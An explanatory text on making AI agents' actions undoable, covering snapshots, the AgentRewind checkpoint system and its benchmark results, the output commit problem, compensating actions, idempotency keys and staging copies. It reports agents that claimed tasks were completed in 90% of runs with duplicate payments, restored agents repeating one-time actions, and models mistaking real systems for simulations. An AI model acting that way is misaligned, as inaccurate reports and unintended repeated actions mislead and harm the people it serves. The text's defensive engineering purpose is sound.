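Soteria and CaMeL limit what an agent may do. Engineers can also change the system the agent works in so that the agent can undo its mistakes.

Suppose the goal is reachable from state s, and an action leads from s to s′. If some sequence of actions leads from s′ back to s, the goal is still reachable, because the agent can return to s and proceed from there. By induction, an agent that can undo every action never reaches a dead end, provided the goal was reachable at the start. Every action in Blocksworld can be undone, since the hand can put back any block it has moved.

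*Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) shows that an undo can rule out dead ends without restoring the exact earlier state. Every fact that was true before must be true again, but other facts may be true as well. For example, a traveller who goes from one town to the next and back has still visited the second town. The extra facts do no harm as long as no precondition or goal requires a fact to be false.

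In the database example, *back-up* and *copy* need no undo because they make nothing false. *Switch* and *delete-old* make facts false, and no action in the model reverses either.

### Snapshots as an undo action

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state. It gives the domain model a *restore* action that leads from any later state back to the saved one. The system then has no dead ends, which is required for replanning to be certain of success.

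An agent that converts ten tables in place, with a 10% risk of destroying each one, has only about a 35% chance of converting them all. If it takes a snapshot before each conversion, and restores the table and retries after a failure, it will eventually convert every table. This takes about 22 actions on average, including snapshots and restores, compared with 20 for the safe method of exporting and importing. It assumes that the agent notices each failure and that a second attempt can turn out differently.

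Software offers several ways to return to an earlier state. Version control systems such as Git store earlier versions of files. A database transaction groups changes so that the database can discard them all any time before the program commits them. Containers, which are isolated environments for running programs, can start again from a saved image.

Each method saves only part of the state. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that some coding agents reset their files with Git but leave running programs unchanged. A program may then still hold data in memory from files that the reset changed or deleted. DeltaBox therefore saves and restores files and process memory together.

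### How AgentRewind works

An agent also has its own state, the context, which is the record of instructions, tool calls and results that its language model reads. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates a checkpoint of the context and the files in the agent's working directory every time the language model makes a decision. AgentRewind keeps the file versions in a separate Git repository.

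The agent itself decides when to go back and how far:

1. It asks for a list of possible return points. Each entry summarises one decision of the language model, the tool calls that followed and the files they changed.
2. It chooses a return point and writes a note about the failed attempt, for example which assumption proved wrong and what to try instead.
3. AgentRewind restores the files and the context to that point. It reads the earlier tool results from its log and doesn't run the tools again.
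4. It adds the new note, along with the notes from any earlier rewinds, to the restored context. The agent then continues from there.

The note is the only thing the agent keeps from the abandoned attempt. Without it, the language model would receive almost the same input as before and could easily make the same mistake.

### What rewinding added in experiments

Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has a hidden, ordered checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program reports the first requirement that the work fails. The agent can then revise and resubmit, but the run ends if five submissions in a row fail at the same requirement.

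The table compares results for four methods, averaged over three runs. Progress is the share of the checklist that the final work satisfies before its first failure.

| Method | GPT-5.4: solved | GPT-5.4: progress | GPT-5.4 mini: solved | GPT-5.4 mini: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 81.4% | 33.7% | 64.6% |
| Start again, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 88.8% | 43.1% | 64.5% |
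| Continue, with a safety model reviewing each action | 34.1% | 54.4% | 36.2% | 64.5% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 94.3% | 51.2% | 73.5% |

One task shows why an intermediate return point can help. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of image files, six of them deliberately malformed, without changing them. Under three of the methods, GPT-5.4 mini ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, or otherwise failed to finish:

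- The agent that continued had overwritten the six files. It made new malformed files, but their contents differed from the originals.
- The agent that started again got the original files back but lost its finished repairs. It made 26 new attempts, and none met every requirement.
- With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before the catalogue step. It kept the repairs, recovered the files and finished the task.

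A second experiment used 50 runs that had already failed. Starting from identical copies of each failed state, AgentRewind rescued 30% of the runs and continuing rescued 8%. The gain was smaller on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, where AgentRewind scored 83.1% and continuing scored 78.7%.

With GPT-5.4, success fell from 87.8% with full rewinding to 65.9% when AgentRewind restored only the files, and to 43.9% when it restored only the context. Restoring only the context did much worse than never rewinding (62.2%), probably because the restored context describes files that have since changed, so the agent plans from a false initial state. Success was also low without the notes, at 51.2%.

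These results depend on a checker that reports the agent's errors, as Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge. In the database example, nothing reports the late order, so the agent would have no reason to go back. The experiments also set no limit on tokens or time, and most jobs don't come with a program that will test repeated submissions. Going back also doesn't help if the fault lies in the instructions, which is one reason restoring the agents' state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

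### The output commit problem

AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the working directory. If the agent has sent an email, paid a bill or disclosed a password, rewinding removes the action from the agent's context but doesn't undo it.

Researchers in distributed systems call the underlying difficulty the output commit problem. Suppose several computers recover from crashes by returning to saved states. If one returns to a state from before it sent a message to another, the second can be rolled back too, but a customer who has taken banknotes from a cash machine can't be. Before releasing output that can't be undone, the system must therefore make sure that it will never return to a state from before the release. It usually does this by writing enough to disk to rebuild the sending state after a crash.

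Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, identify restored agents as a case of the same problem. The problem is harder when an agent rewinds on purpose, because the aim is to abandon the state from which it sent the output, and rebuilding that state would defeat this aim.

The agent's runtime, the program that carries out its tool calls, can instead hold the output back. In the design of *Cordon* (2026), the runtime holds emails and other outside effects until it has checked and committed the whole group of actions. If the check fails, it discards the local changes and sends nothing. This works well for a notification at the end of a job, but not when the agent needs the result to continue, such as a payment's confirmation number or a reply to an email.

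### Reversing and compensating

After an outside effect has occurred, the agent may still be able to make up for it. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, distinguish three kinds of action:

| Kind of action | What the agent can do afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state completely | Clear a draft text field |
| Compensatable | Counterbalance the effect with another action | Send a cancellation after a mistaken notification |
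| Irreversible | Neither | Complete a financial settlement |

A trip booking can include all three. In an example from *Atomix* (2026), the agent can get a refund for a flight hold and cancel a hotel room for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation email.

A compensating action needs its own entry in the domain model. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that such an action requires its own permissions, can fail in its own ways and may not remove every consequence. For example, a shop can refund an order after the warehouse has shipped the goods, a pattern that *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls "phantom compensation". The latter paper also warns against compensating when nobody knows whether the original action happened, since the shop might refund a payment it never received.

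Whether compensation is good enough depends on the goal. A refund after a double charge is enough if the goal is for the customer to have paid once by the end. But if the goal is that the shop never charges the customer twice, no later action can help, because that goal applies to the whole run and not just its final state.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

If the network loses the reply to a successful payment request, a client that resends the request may pay twice. The standard protection is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to the request. The service executes the request at most once per key and answers any repeat with the original result, so the client can safely resend it with the same key until it gets a reply.

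Checking before resending is a weaker protection. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no agent can avoid duplicates by checking alone if a request may arrive arbitrarily late. When a request times out, it may have been lost or may still be on its way, and the agent's check finds nothing in either case. An agent that eventually resends a lost request will therefore also resend one that is still on its way, and both copies can take effect.

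Li's experiments with simulated services are consistent with the proof. When a reply got lost after the action had succeeded, six frontier models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs. In a comparison of four models across several kinds of fault, letting every service accept keys reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it on the retry. In the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of runs with a duplicate.

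In those tests, the first request was still in the agents' context. Restoring an agent to an earlier point removes that request, so the language model has to write it again. An ordinary program would produce the same request, but a language model may word it differently or generate a new reference number. According to Zheng and colleagues, this can happen even with the model's randomness turned off, because of rounding differences in the hardware. The service then receives a new key and executes the action again.

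Zheng and colleagues tested this with simulated services and an agent running the small model Qwen3-32B. The agent repeated a one-time action in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. The sample is small, but they also found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

Computing the key from the request does not solve the problem. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the key depends on the agent, the type of action, the content of the request and the approximate time. This protects against duplicates when the agent soon resends an identical request, but a reworded or much later request gets a different key. A safer key would identify the intended action, such as "refund for order 1234", and the runtime would store it where a restore can't erase it.

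Some services make repeating an action harmless even without an idempotency key. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models in cases where an action succeeded but the reply was lost. Simply retrying caused duplicates in 53% of trials, but never when the action changed a database's structure, because the database already contained the change and rejected the second attempt.

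### A record that survives the restore

After a restore, the agent's context no longer matches the outside world. It omits all emails sent and payments made since the checkpoint, so a new plan may repeat them. AgentRewind's notes can mention these actions, but only if the language model includes them.

ACRFence would keep a log of irreversible tool calls outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call means the same as an old one, ACRFence would return the old result without running the call. If the new call differs in substance, such as having a different recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues have not implemented this design, and the comparing model could make mistakes.

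*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces that judgement with an exact check. In the paper's example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. The school approves one purchase, and the agent authorises payment to supplier R. The agent then restores a checkpoint from before the approval so that it can look at supplier L. The restored files show neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent could ask for a second approval or pay a second supplier.

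Their checker works from a record that the agent can't alter. The checker lists every way the task can still finish within the rules, then removes those that could leave a required result impossible to achieve. The restore may go ahead only if at least one way remains. Otherwise the checker returns a proof that no safe way exists. Besides past calls and approvals, the record must show which calls refer to the same action. Otherwise the checker can't tell whether "approve the purchase" repeats the old approval or asks for a new one. The theorem prover Lean has checked the proofs about the core of the checker. As with a plan validator, the verdict is reliable only if the rules and the record are correct.

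### Undoing the database move

Suppose the agent takes a snapshot of both servers and the website's settings at 12:50, before it starts, and stores it elsewhere. It then carries out the usual plan. The late order arrives at 14:02, the switch happens at 14:05 and the deletion at 14:10.

| Step | What the snapshot can restore | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| back-up | The earlier contents of both servers | A backup sent to another company's storage |
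| copy | The earlier contents of the new server | The disclosure of customer data to the new server's host |
| switch | The website's settings | Payments and confirmation emails for orders placed since 12:50 |
| delete-old | The records that existed at 12:50 | The loss of the late order |

At 15:00, the agent notices the missing order. Restoring everything would make matters worse by erasing every order customers have placed on the new server since 14:05. Their payments would remain, but the shop would have no record of what they had bought.

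At the start of this section, we assumed that only the agent changes the system. If customers are also using the system, *restore* undoes their changes along with the agent's. That makes *restore* destructive, so an agent should treat it as carefully as a deletion.

A second snapshot or a backup of the old server, taken between the switch and the deletion, would help. The agent could load it onto a separate machine and add only the missing order to the new server. An even simpler precaution is to shut the old server down at 14:10 and delete its data a week later. The step remains reversible for that week, which gives people time to notice that something is missing.

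### Dry runs and staging copies

If an action can't be undone, the agent can test it first. In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it, as Terraform does when it lists its planned changes. The report reflects the real system, but it may be out of date by the time the agent acts. Dry runs also work poorly for a series of steps that depend on each other. For example, if a plan copies data and then switches to the copy, a dry run of the switch would fail until the copy exists.

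A staging copy is a replica of the production system on which the agent can carry out the whole plan. This tests whether the real commands have the effects listed in the domain model, which a plan validator assumes. If the copy tool always leaves out one table, a run on the replica can reveal it.

Success on the replica carries over to production only if the two agree on everything the plan relies on. They often differ in ways that matter:

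- **Data.** Suppose one record contains a character that crashes the copy tool. A replica with a random 1% of the records has only a 1% chance of including it.
- **Outside events.** Nobody shops on a staging copy, so the late order never arrives. The plan that loses it would pass every test.
- **Chance.** A command that destroys data 10% of the time passes a single test nine times out of ten. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

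Engineers can reduce the first difference by building the replica from a full snapshot, but this takes more storage and creates another copy of private customer data. They can reduce the second by generating artificial orders during the test, but an engineer who thought to do this would probably also have thought to stop writes.

The replica also has to be separate from production. If it contains working passwords for the payment service or the mail server, a test can charge or email real customers. The agent must know which system it is connected to, but it may be wrong, as when Claude models mistook real companies' systems for simulations. Staging credentials that production rejects are a better safeguard than an instruction in the prompt, because they protect production even when the agent is mistaken.
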